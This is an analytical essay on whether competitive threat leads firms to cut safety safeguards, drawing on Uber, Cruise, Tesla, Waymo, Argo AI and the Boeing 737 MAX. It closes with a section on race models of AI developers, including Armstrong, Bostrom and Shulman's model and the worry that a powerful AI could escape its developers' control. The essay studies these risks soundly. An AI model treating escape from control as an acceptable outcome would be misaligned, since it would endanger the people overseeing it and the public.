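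Uber made these changes while it was still behind its rivals and still felt pressed. At a meeting in September 2018, ATG's senior managers were told, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019." But a death, a federal investigation and Arizona's suspension of its testing had given Uber much stronger reasons to have safeguards. Restoring them slowed the program, and as of the NTSB's report in November 2019, Uber was limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

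Uber's self-driving cars did not catch up with its rivals'. An ATG manager wrote to Khosrowshahi that the unit had failed to make meaningful progress after five years and about $2.5 billion, and many people at Uber thought it would lose the race, according to Efrati. Uber sold the unit to a startup in 2020. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*, reports that Uber now offers other companies' self-driving cars on its network. Those partners have committed 120,000 vehicles, and Uber expects to commit $10 billion to help bring them to market. So far, Uber has survived without its own self-driving car, which Kalanick had thought impossible. If managers had foreseen this in 2017, they would have had much less reason to hurry, although ATG's leaders would still have had their jobs to protect.

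## Did other automated-vehicle programs behave like Uber's?

Comparing Uber with other companies building robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, gives a rough idea of how a company with less to fear would have tested its cars. Uber's records alone can't show this. The other companies worked on the same problem under different degrees of threat. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, a San Francisco startup that competed with Waymo to expand into new cities. Tesla has staked much of its stock market value on self-driving. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google and would survive comfortably without robotaxis. Ford and Volkswagen jointly backed the developer Argo AI and closed it in 2022.

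### Cruise's race for new cities

GM bought Cruise in 2016 to fend off the threat from Alphabet, Apple and Uber, according to Automotive World. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) calls the startup a "lifeline" for GM. *GM boss Mary Barra’s high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs* (Hetzner, 2023) describes it as a chance for GM to escape Wall Street's view of Detroit as a has-been. These journalists' accounts of GM's motives are weaker evidence of fear than Kalanick's private emails about Google. GM was also in no immediate danger, since around the end of 2023 it was planning to return billions of dollars to its shareholders.

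Cruise sped up after its co-founder, Kyle Vogt, took over as chief executive around the start of 2022. By the end of that year it had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco. Parker and colleagues report that in 2023 it aimed to reach ten cities by December, and Space War reports that it planned to enter more than a dozen others in 2024. It had publicly forecast $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

For *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*, Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers. One said that the cars "were not ready" and that staff had said so at the time, and described cars that froze in the middle of intersections and couldn't detect objects close to the ground. Another said that Vogt made deployment decisions "on the fly at night" in 2023. But a third said that the cars were "thoroughly tested" when paid service began in 2022, and that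 Cruise shrank or stopped the fleet over even small problems at that time. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the praise is for 2022 and the sharpest complaints are about the expansion that followed.

The link to a rival is more direct at Cruise than at Uber. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that people at Cruise's management meetings described Vogt as determined to establish the company across the country before Waymo did, and compared the race to the early contest between Uber and Lyft.

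That comparison suggests ambition at least as much as fear. Vogt apparently wanted to dominate a new market, whereas Kalanick thought that losing would destroy an existing business. Vogt also believed that Cruise would save more lives the faster it moved, according to former employees cited in New York Times passages that Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise* reproduces. That belief might have led him to hurry even without a rival. Cruise's employees also had a financial reason to hurry, because the company paid them partly in its own stock.

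It is also unclear whether GM pushed Cruise to hurry or tried to slow it down. One former employee told Mathews of a constant undertone that "GM expects us to produce" and that Waymo was better. But Welch reports that GM executives, including Craig Glidden, the company's top lawyer, asked before the crash whether Cruise's processes were robust enough. Some people at Cruise wanted fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. Vogt dismissed the concerns. The executives' questions are some evidence against the idea that GM's fear of obsolescence drove the expansion, though GM controlled Cruise's board and could have ordered it to slow down.

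### The crash and what investigators left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car dragged the woman because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, according to a summary Cruise published. The software had tracked her correctly before the crash. After the impact, the car pulled out of traffic, as programmed for a side collision, when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

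The car reached about 7 mph while dragging her, according to Fortune (2023). At that speed a car covers 20 feet in two seconds, so the movement probably lasted only a few seconds. Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, since the car had already begun to pull over when the first video reached them. A safety operator in the driver's seat would probably have kept the car still. But Waymo's robotaxis were also driving in San Francisco without operators by then, so the lack of an operator doesn't by itself show that Cruise cut its safety margin further than Waymo did.

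The expansion may have mattered more because it increased the number of miles the cars drove. Suppose a flaw in the software appears once every 5 million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would take about a year to drive that far, while a fleet four times as large would take about three months. Each car is no more dangerous than before, but engineers have much less time to find the flaw in simulation before it hurts someone.

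Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators and the press. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, examined more than 200,000 documents, and found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met government officials on October 3. Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's representatives didn't mention the dragging aloud. Senior staff also left it out of what they told reporters, because they were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident.

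Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, but said the evidence didn't establish that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. California's utilities commission, however, alleged that Cruise had tried to conceal the car's behavior for more than two weeks, and Cruise later agreed to a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to a headline carried with the Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

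The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, did not assess whether Cruise's cars were safe or whether the company had expanded too quickly. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a commentary on the review, Smith points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The report does mention that Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, "at the urging of GM", but Smith notes that it gives no names or quotations for that exchange. The fullest investigation of Cruise therefore contains almost nothing about GM, the incumbent whose fears are in question.

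Vogt resigned in November 2023, and GM took control of Cruise, cut its annual budget by $1 billion and gave a new chief safety officer a veto over each step in returning its cars to the road. When Cruise resumed supervised tests in Phoenix in May 2024, it put two safety drivers in each car, according to a New York Times article in The Star. Glidden, by then one of Cruise's presidents, admitted that "Cruise was really moving fast and other competitors were not."

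In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM left the market in response to Waymo's growing lead over Cruise, which had stalled.

GM's worry about self-driving rivals predates everything Cruise did under its ownership, so Cruise passes the timing test only weakly. It also passes the gain test, because the aim of its expansion was speed. The records test is better supported for Cruise than for Uber, since several people linked Cruise's hurry to Waymo. However, their accounts are anonymous and describe a wish to win more than a fear that the company wouldn't survive. The comparison test depends largely on Waymo, which entered new cities more slowly.

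### Tesla's shrinking backup

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a Tesla owners' club in June 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between the company being "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". This sounds even more alarmed than Kalanick's statement, but Tesla was selling cars at a profit, and Musk was talking about the company's value and didn't name a rival that might destroy it. His remark is good evidence that Tesla was under pressure to deliver self-driving cars, but weaker evidence that it faced an existential competitive threat.

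A year earlier, Tesla had stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America, leaving their driver assistance to rely mainly on cameras. Radar still works in fog and glare, so dropping it looks like the loss of a backup. Musk defended the change by saying that radar and cameras sometimes disagree, that the software must then choose between them, and that cameras are much more precise. A second sensor can make a system worse if it often raises false alarms. The change also saved the cost of a part, so it passes the gain test, but nothing in Musk's technical explanation connects it to a rival.

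Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. About a dozen Model Y cars carried passengers with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla began removing these safety monitors on January 22, 2026. On September 3 it put its first Cybercabs into service. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger or monitor could not take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

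*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in federal data from July 2025 through September 2026. Nineteen happened with monitors on board and 24 in driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles. The driverless crashes ran at three a month from May to July, rose to nine in August, then fell to six in September.

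In five of the 43 crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of those, the car had stopped or couldn't continue without help. Remote drivers are meant to be a backup, but they can't see the road as well as someone in the car. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox.

In the newest figures, the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, and that the only two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver.

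Tesla says that drivers using its Full Self-Driving software, which customers must supervise, have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. It also told NHTSA that it certified the Cybercab as compliant with every applicable standard and plans to expand gradually. Tesla can add that it had far more supervised driving to learn from than any rival; Hetzner put its data at 500 million miles in late 2023. However, the customers who supervise the software aren't trained safety operators. Motorhead argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes, and that even the company's own reports show fewer miles between collisions than before.

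Tesla's record is hard to compare with Waymo's. Waymo has driven far more driverless miles, so it has far more crashes to report. Crash rates per mile are comparable only if the driving conditions are similar, because city streets, freeways and parking lots produce different kinds of accident. Companies also report minor bumps, including some at walking pace, whereas Waymo's best-known safety claim covers only serious crashes. Tesla's claim for Full Self-Driving is about software and an attentive human working together, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

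Serious crashes would be the fairest measure, but Tesla's driverless fleet is too new to have many. If one crash in 2 million miles sent someone to the hospital, the true rate could plausibly be from one every 360,000 miles to one every 80 million. Federal crash records are also redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe newly identified deaths in cars with Tesla's driver assistance switched on and question how much the public can learn from those records.

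Removing the monitors passes the timing test and has an obvious financial benefit, because a robotaxi with an employee in the front seat costs about as much to run as a taxi. No internal documents like Uber's show why Tesla acted when it did. The comparison test is also hard to apply, because every company that wants a driverless service has to remove the operator eventually. The question is how much evidence it should have first. Seven months with a small fleet seems short, but Tesla would say the testing began years earlier in its customers' cars.

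### Is Waymo careful, or just ahead?

Waymo drove 20 million miles with people at the wheel before it sent cars out without them, according to Mathews. It has run driverless taxis around Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since late 2022, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities. When it enters a new place, it still runs trials on closed courses before phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. By Waymo's own figures, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

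Even so, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its other markets, which the order didn't require. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it also recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, for two separate faults. The first was that cars failed to stay out of closed freeway lanes, which they had done eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9. The second involved police hand signals, and Waymo had already corrected the software for it. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

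Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that its cars hit nothing. The incidents would therefore not appear in its crash statistics, although they suggest a thin safety margin.

Some of these problems came back after Waymo thought it had fixed them. The company had already recalled thousands of cars over freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). November's suspension was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). NHTSA is also asking whether a 2025 software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with their stop signs out. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo said the update was complete (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).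 NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child outside an elementary school. A transport researcher told KQED that Waymo had not been very open with its data recently (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

So Waymo, the program facing the least competitive threat, has also put cars on the road before they could handle everything they would meet there. This counts against blaming every failure at Cruise or Tesla on competition. But Waymo tested for longer before it removed its operators, and there are three obvious explanations for this.

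Waymo's lead may explain some of its caution, since a company that is years ahead loses little by waiting. But Cruise beat Waymo to paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and then announced one new city after another, and Waymo didn't try to match its pace. This suggests that Waymo's caution didn't depend entirely on being ahead, although its managers may have thought Cruise's lead was mostly for show.

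Alphabet's money surely helped Waymo, because a driverless car program can lose billions before it earns anything. But money can't be the whole explanation, because GM also put more than $10 billion into Cruise. How long a parent company will wait for results may matter more, and GM had promised its investors that Cruise would bring in revenue soon.

Culture is the hardest explanation to test. Waymo began as a Google research project, and its engineers may have developed more careful habits than people at a startup. But most of the evidence for a careful culture is the same careful behavior that the culture is supposed to explain.

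### Ford and Volkswagen walk away

Ford and Volkswagen, also incumbents, had much the same reason as GM to fear robotaxis. In October 2022 they shut down Argo AI. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort into driver assistance. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars were a long way off and that Ford might not need to develop the technology itself. According to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), every American carmaker except Tesla had given up on robotaxis by the end of 2024.

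Ford accepted a large, certain loss on Argo rather than rush its cars onto the road in the hope of catching Waymo. That counts against any simple claim that threatened incumbents gamble. The 2005 model by Aghion and colleagues would predict that choice from a discouraged laggard. Ford could also afford to quit because its trucks were still selling.

However, Farley's explanation suggests that Ford no longer saw the threat as urgent, so Argo's closure can't show how companies behave when they feel threatened. It is better evidence that executives revise their forecasts, and that fear of a new technology can fade before it leads to anything reckless. Argo had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, so no investigator published its internal emails, and it may have made safety cuts that outsiders never heard about.

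### Five programs side by side

| Program | Threat | Position in the race | Safeguards changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Chief executive privately feared Google; managers feared closure of the unit | Far behind | Volvo's emergency braking off, hard braking delayed, second operator removed | Pedestrian killed in 2018; unit sold in 2020 |
| Cruise (GM) | Long-term threat to GM; heavy losses at Cruise | Close rival to Waymo in 2023 | Rapid expansion despite internal warnings | Pedestrian dragged in 2023; GM quit in 2024 |
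| Tesla | Musk tied the company's worth to self-driving | Behind Waymo in driverless service | Radar dropped; safety monitors removed after seven months | 43 robotaxi crashes by September 2026; still expanding |
| Waymo (Alphabet) | Little threat to Alphabet | Ahead | Operators removed in stages after long testing | Recalls and a California freeway ban in 2026; operating in 15 cities |
| Argo AI (Ford, Volkswagen) | Long-term threat to both owners | Behind | None known | Closed in 2022 |

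In the table, the three programs under the most pressure moved fastest or gave up the most protection, and the one under the least pressure tested longest. This pattern fits the claim, but none of the three high-pressure programs passes all four tests. The records on Uber and Cruise show haste, but they don't show that fear for the parent company's survival led to a particular cut. Tesla's reasons are mostly not public.

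Even if the most threatened programs were exactly the ones that cut safeguards, five programs would be too few to show that threat was the cause. If threat had no effect and three of the five cut safeguards for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in ten chance that those three were the most threatened, because there are ten ways to choose three programs from five. The pattern is also imperfect, since Ford and General Motors faced similar threats, but Ford ended its robotaxi program a year before a GM robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

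The scoring may also be biased, because whoever rates the competitive threat to each company already knows which ones had notorious crashes and may look harder for signs that they felt threatened. The companies also differ in many other ways. Kalanick, Vogt and Musk were all impatient chief executives who clashed with regulators, and they might have hurried even without a serious rival.

Changes within a single company are more informative because they hold some of these differences constant. Cruise was further behind Waymo in 2024 than in 2023, so if competitive threat were the main influence on its safety margin, it should have hurried more. Instead it put two people in each car. Cruise had lost its California permit and most of its leaders because of the crash, and those losses evidently influenced it more than Waymo's growing lead did. Uber also tested more carefully after its crash,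 while still behind. But both companies had new reasons to fear another accident, so neither case isolates the effect of a rival's progress. Waymo may eventually provide a clearer example. If Tesla catches up and Waymo then starts shortening its tests while its parent and most of its staff stay the same, its lead will look like the better explanation for its earlier patience.

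## Does strict safety regulation prevent the effect? The case of aviation

Uber and its rivals tested self-driving cars in Arizona under light rules, and a stricter regulator might have preserved their safety margins however much they feared each other. Aviation offers a way to check because it is strictly regulated. A company can't sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigates accidents, and victims can sue.

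University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Anyone who works in the system can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the pooled data for warning signs before an accident happens. Rasmussen wanted competing firms to have such indicators. But a low accident rate doesn't show that competition has no effect, because better technology has also made flying safer. It is more useful to look at what happened when competition or profits changed.

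### More competition, fewer fatal accidents

In a 2020 study from the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt looked for a race to the bottom in aviation safety and found little sign of one. Gupta (2020), summarizing the study, describes a "gentle race to the top" instead. Hunt was interested in how the industry adopts AI, and favored starting with uses such as route planning and predicting when parts need maintenance, well before flight control. Hunt also stressed that countries need compatible rules, because trade and travel require them to accept each other's safety approvals. A manufacturer that sells worldwide gains little from a lax regulator at home if foreign regulators can reject its planes.

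But the industry's slow adoption of AI is limited evidence about whether it would stay cautious under a serious competitive threat, because in 2020 no planemaker had much reason to think that a rival's AI would put it out of business.

Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled US airlines' fares and routes. Airlines couldn't undercut each other on price, so they competed on service. In a survey of the research, the MIT economist Nancy Rose explains the fear that price competition after deregulation would lead airlines to save money on qualities that passengers can't easily observe. Deregulation removed the limits on competition but left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in place, so it comes close to an experiment on whether such rules are enough to protect safety when competition increases.

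A 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year under regulation and 3.8 afterward, while passenger deaths fell from about 168 a year to 122. Flying was already getting safer before deregulation, so this comparison makes deregulation look better than it should. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, compared accident rates with the earlier trend. She found no decline in safety, and weak evidence that accident rates had improved faster than the trend.

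So fiercer competition did not make American flying more dangerous overall. But because a few large carriers operated a big share of the flights, an industry average could hide safety problems at weaker airlines.

### Thin profits at small airlines

To look for that trouble, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin the year before. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. The model was

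expected accidents = departures × e^(bm + other factors)

where m is the margin and b measures how strongly it affects the accident rate. The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and whatever changed for all airlines in a given year.

Rose estimated b at about −0.97. An airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, would have about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from some airlines having managers who are better at both profits and safety.

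The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines. For carriers with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin goes with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. For the six largest, including American, Delta and United, profits had no clear effect. The accident data were too sparse to establish that the two groups differed, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. The incident data showed a clear difference, but they depend on what airlines choose to report.

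Rose suggests that the FAA may constrain the largest airlines more tightly, or that these airlines may find it easier to raise money. The first explanation would mean that close supervision prevents the effect. The second would make this another case of financial distress, much like that of the small factories facing Chinese imports.

Earlier studies had found little connection between finances and accidents, but they covered few airlines over short periods. William Evans studied 105 carriers from 1970 to 1987 and got almost the same estimate as Rose, but with less precision. However, according to BYU, where Peter Madsen taught, his later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% gap between its results and its profit goal.

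In Madsen's data, the riskiest airlines were those close to their targets, where a small saving could determine whether they met them. Airlines in serious financial trouble were safer. This fits the theory that managers become cautious when they focus on survival and counts against the idea that desperate firms gamble, at least in an industry where one crash can put an airline out of business. Struggling airlines may also be safer because they attract more inspections.

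### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

The Boeing case most challenges confidence in regulation, because Boeing was a large, rich company under the same regulator as the big airlines. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it relies heavily on Boeing's emails, presentations and test records.

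In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised to use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees the next month that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on its competing plane, the 737. He expected Boeing to build an entirely new plane by the end of the decade.

Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than ten years, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July 2011 it ordered 260 Airbus planes, half of them A320neos. It also committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines, a version that Boeing did not formally launch until August, as the 737 MAX. That year, one analyst estimated that the new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

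The new engines were too big to fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

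On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157.

### The million-dollar training clause

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without flight simulator training. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. With 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

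The aim had a safety rationale, since pilots may make fewer mistakes in a plane that handles like the one they know. But it also gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". The same year, managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup way of calculating airspeed, citing its cost and the risk that pilots would then need simulator training.

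Boeing also had evidence in 2012 that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS activated by mistake. When this happened in a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds but did not then reassess what would happen if the system failed. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

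### A rival, but not the end of Boeing

The MAX passes the timing test because Boeing made all these decisions after Airbus launched the A320neo. It mostly passes the gain test too, since updating the 737 saved billions of dollars and several years, and avoiding simulator training helped Boeing keep the price up. Using a single sensor is harder to explain by what Boeing gained. The plane already had a second sensor, so using both would have needed little new hardware, though it might have made MCAS more complicated to certify.

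Boeing's records are better than Uber's. The 2013 minutes connect the decision about MCAS directly to certification and training, and the Southwest contract shows what training was worth to Boeing. To lower costs, Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from retesting the plane's electronics, according to a 2012 presentation. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, company stock for keeping to schedule. Teal later told investigators he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The evidence is weaker on competition, because the 2013 minutes refer to costs, certification and training but not to Airbus. Even a planemaker with no rival might want to spare its customers the cost of training, because they would then pay more for the plane.

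The case is weakest when Boeing is compared with Airbus and with its own earlier record. Airbus had also put new engines on an older plane, so that choice alone doesn't show that a firm was reacting to a competitive threat. Boeing had also made similar mistakes before Airbus threatened the 737. After battery fires on Boeing's 787 in 2013, the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight in that plane's certification too. Many current and former employees blamed a change in culture after Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, saying that financial managers had gained influence over engineers. Competition from Airbus may have increased the pressure on a company that already had these faults.

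The threat also doesn't seem to have been existential. The committee calls American's order a "huge strategic blow", but American bought from both companies, and Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX by the time the FAA certified it. Boeing also had enough money to spend $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. The best argument that the threat was existential is that Boeing had lost more than $26 billion producing the 787 by early 2015, so it badly needed the 737 to make money. Even so, if Boeing had waited for a new plane, it would probably have lost a large share of sales for some years but stayed in the airliner business.

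The MAX case is therefore not evidence that a threat to a firm's survival makes it cut safety. It suggests that ordinary competition for sales can be enough to make a rich company reduce a safety margin despite mandatory certification, which is more worrying for regulators.

### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA delegated much of the certification work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked designs on the agency's behalf. They understood the planes better than most outsiders could, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

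At least four of these representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One representative agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. In 2015, one asked whether the system was vulnerable to a single sensor failing, but the design stayed the same. In 2016, another raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

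Some of this was within the rules, which may be the most important finding. Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result. The FAA could certify the MAX as an amended version of a 1967 design, and an international panel later found that the agency had followed its process for doing so. But that process involved reviewing changes one by one, with too little attention to how they worked together. The FAA also exempted Boeing from installing a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, partly because of the cost.

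Accident investigation, usually a great strength of aviation, didn't prevent the second crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months later.

### Penalties after the fact

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families (AIN, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds*, 2021). Boeing admitted concealing changes to MCAS from the FAA group that evaluated the plane (Constantine Cannon, 2021). A Justice Department official said Boeing employees had chosen "the path of profit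 over candor" (The Star, *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup*, 2021).

The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, within the range of what Boeing would have owed Southwest alone if the FAA had required simulator training. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the government's request, despite disagreeing with it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

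Courts have ruled for Boeing in other suits since a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. A Delaware court dismissed a case against its directors and officers, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that shareholders who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety could not sue as a class (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026)). Families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash have continued to take Boeing to trial over damages (Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

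Still, by January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at almost $19 billion, around fifty times the most it could have lost under the Southwest clause. Avoiding simulator training would have made no financial sense if managers had expected anything like that. They evidently thought a crash very unlikely, and a larger penalty does little to deter people who don't believe they are taking a risk.

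### What the rules had to include

Certification could have stopped the MAX only if the FAA had known what Boeing knew. The FAA needed the right to see alarming test results and late design changes, even if no rule required Boeing to disclose them. The people checking the design for the FAA needed a way to report problems without going through their employer, Boeing. They also needed to review the whole plane each time Boeing changed it.

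The FAA's managers had to be willing to act on what they learned. Better information would not have helped in the cases staff described, in which managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. A regulator also needs to be able to ground a plane based on an estimate like the one from December 2018, without waiting for a second crash.

Having more than one regulator helped, as Hunt's argument about trade suggests. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and Boeing could not have sold it worldwide without satisfying them. But foreign authorities had let the plane fly before the crashes, so having several regulators offers much less protection when they all depend on the same incomplete information.

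## What do race models and experiments predict for AI developers?

Investigators could work out what Uber and Boeing had done because people had died and the companies' files were available. Researchers who study AI races worry most about a powerful system escaping its developers' control, which hasn't happened, so they have used mathematical models to study how frontier AI developers would behave if each thought a rival might finish first. The models also bear on whether cutting a safeguard still improves a firm's chance of survival when its rivals make the same cut.

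### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later work usually cites. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

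A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. For a firm under an existential competitive threat that cares only about its own survival, e is close to 1, because a rival's success would end the business, as would a disaster.

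Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They choose the same s, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

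s = µ / 2e

With µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Because both teams cut safety equally, each still wins half the time, as it would if both had kept total safety.

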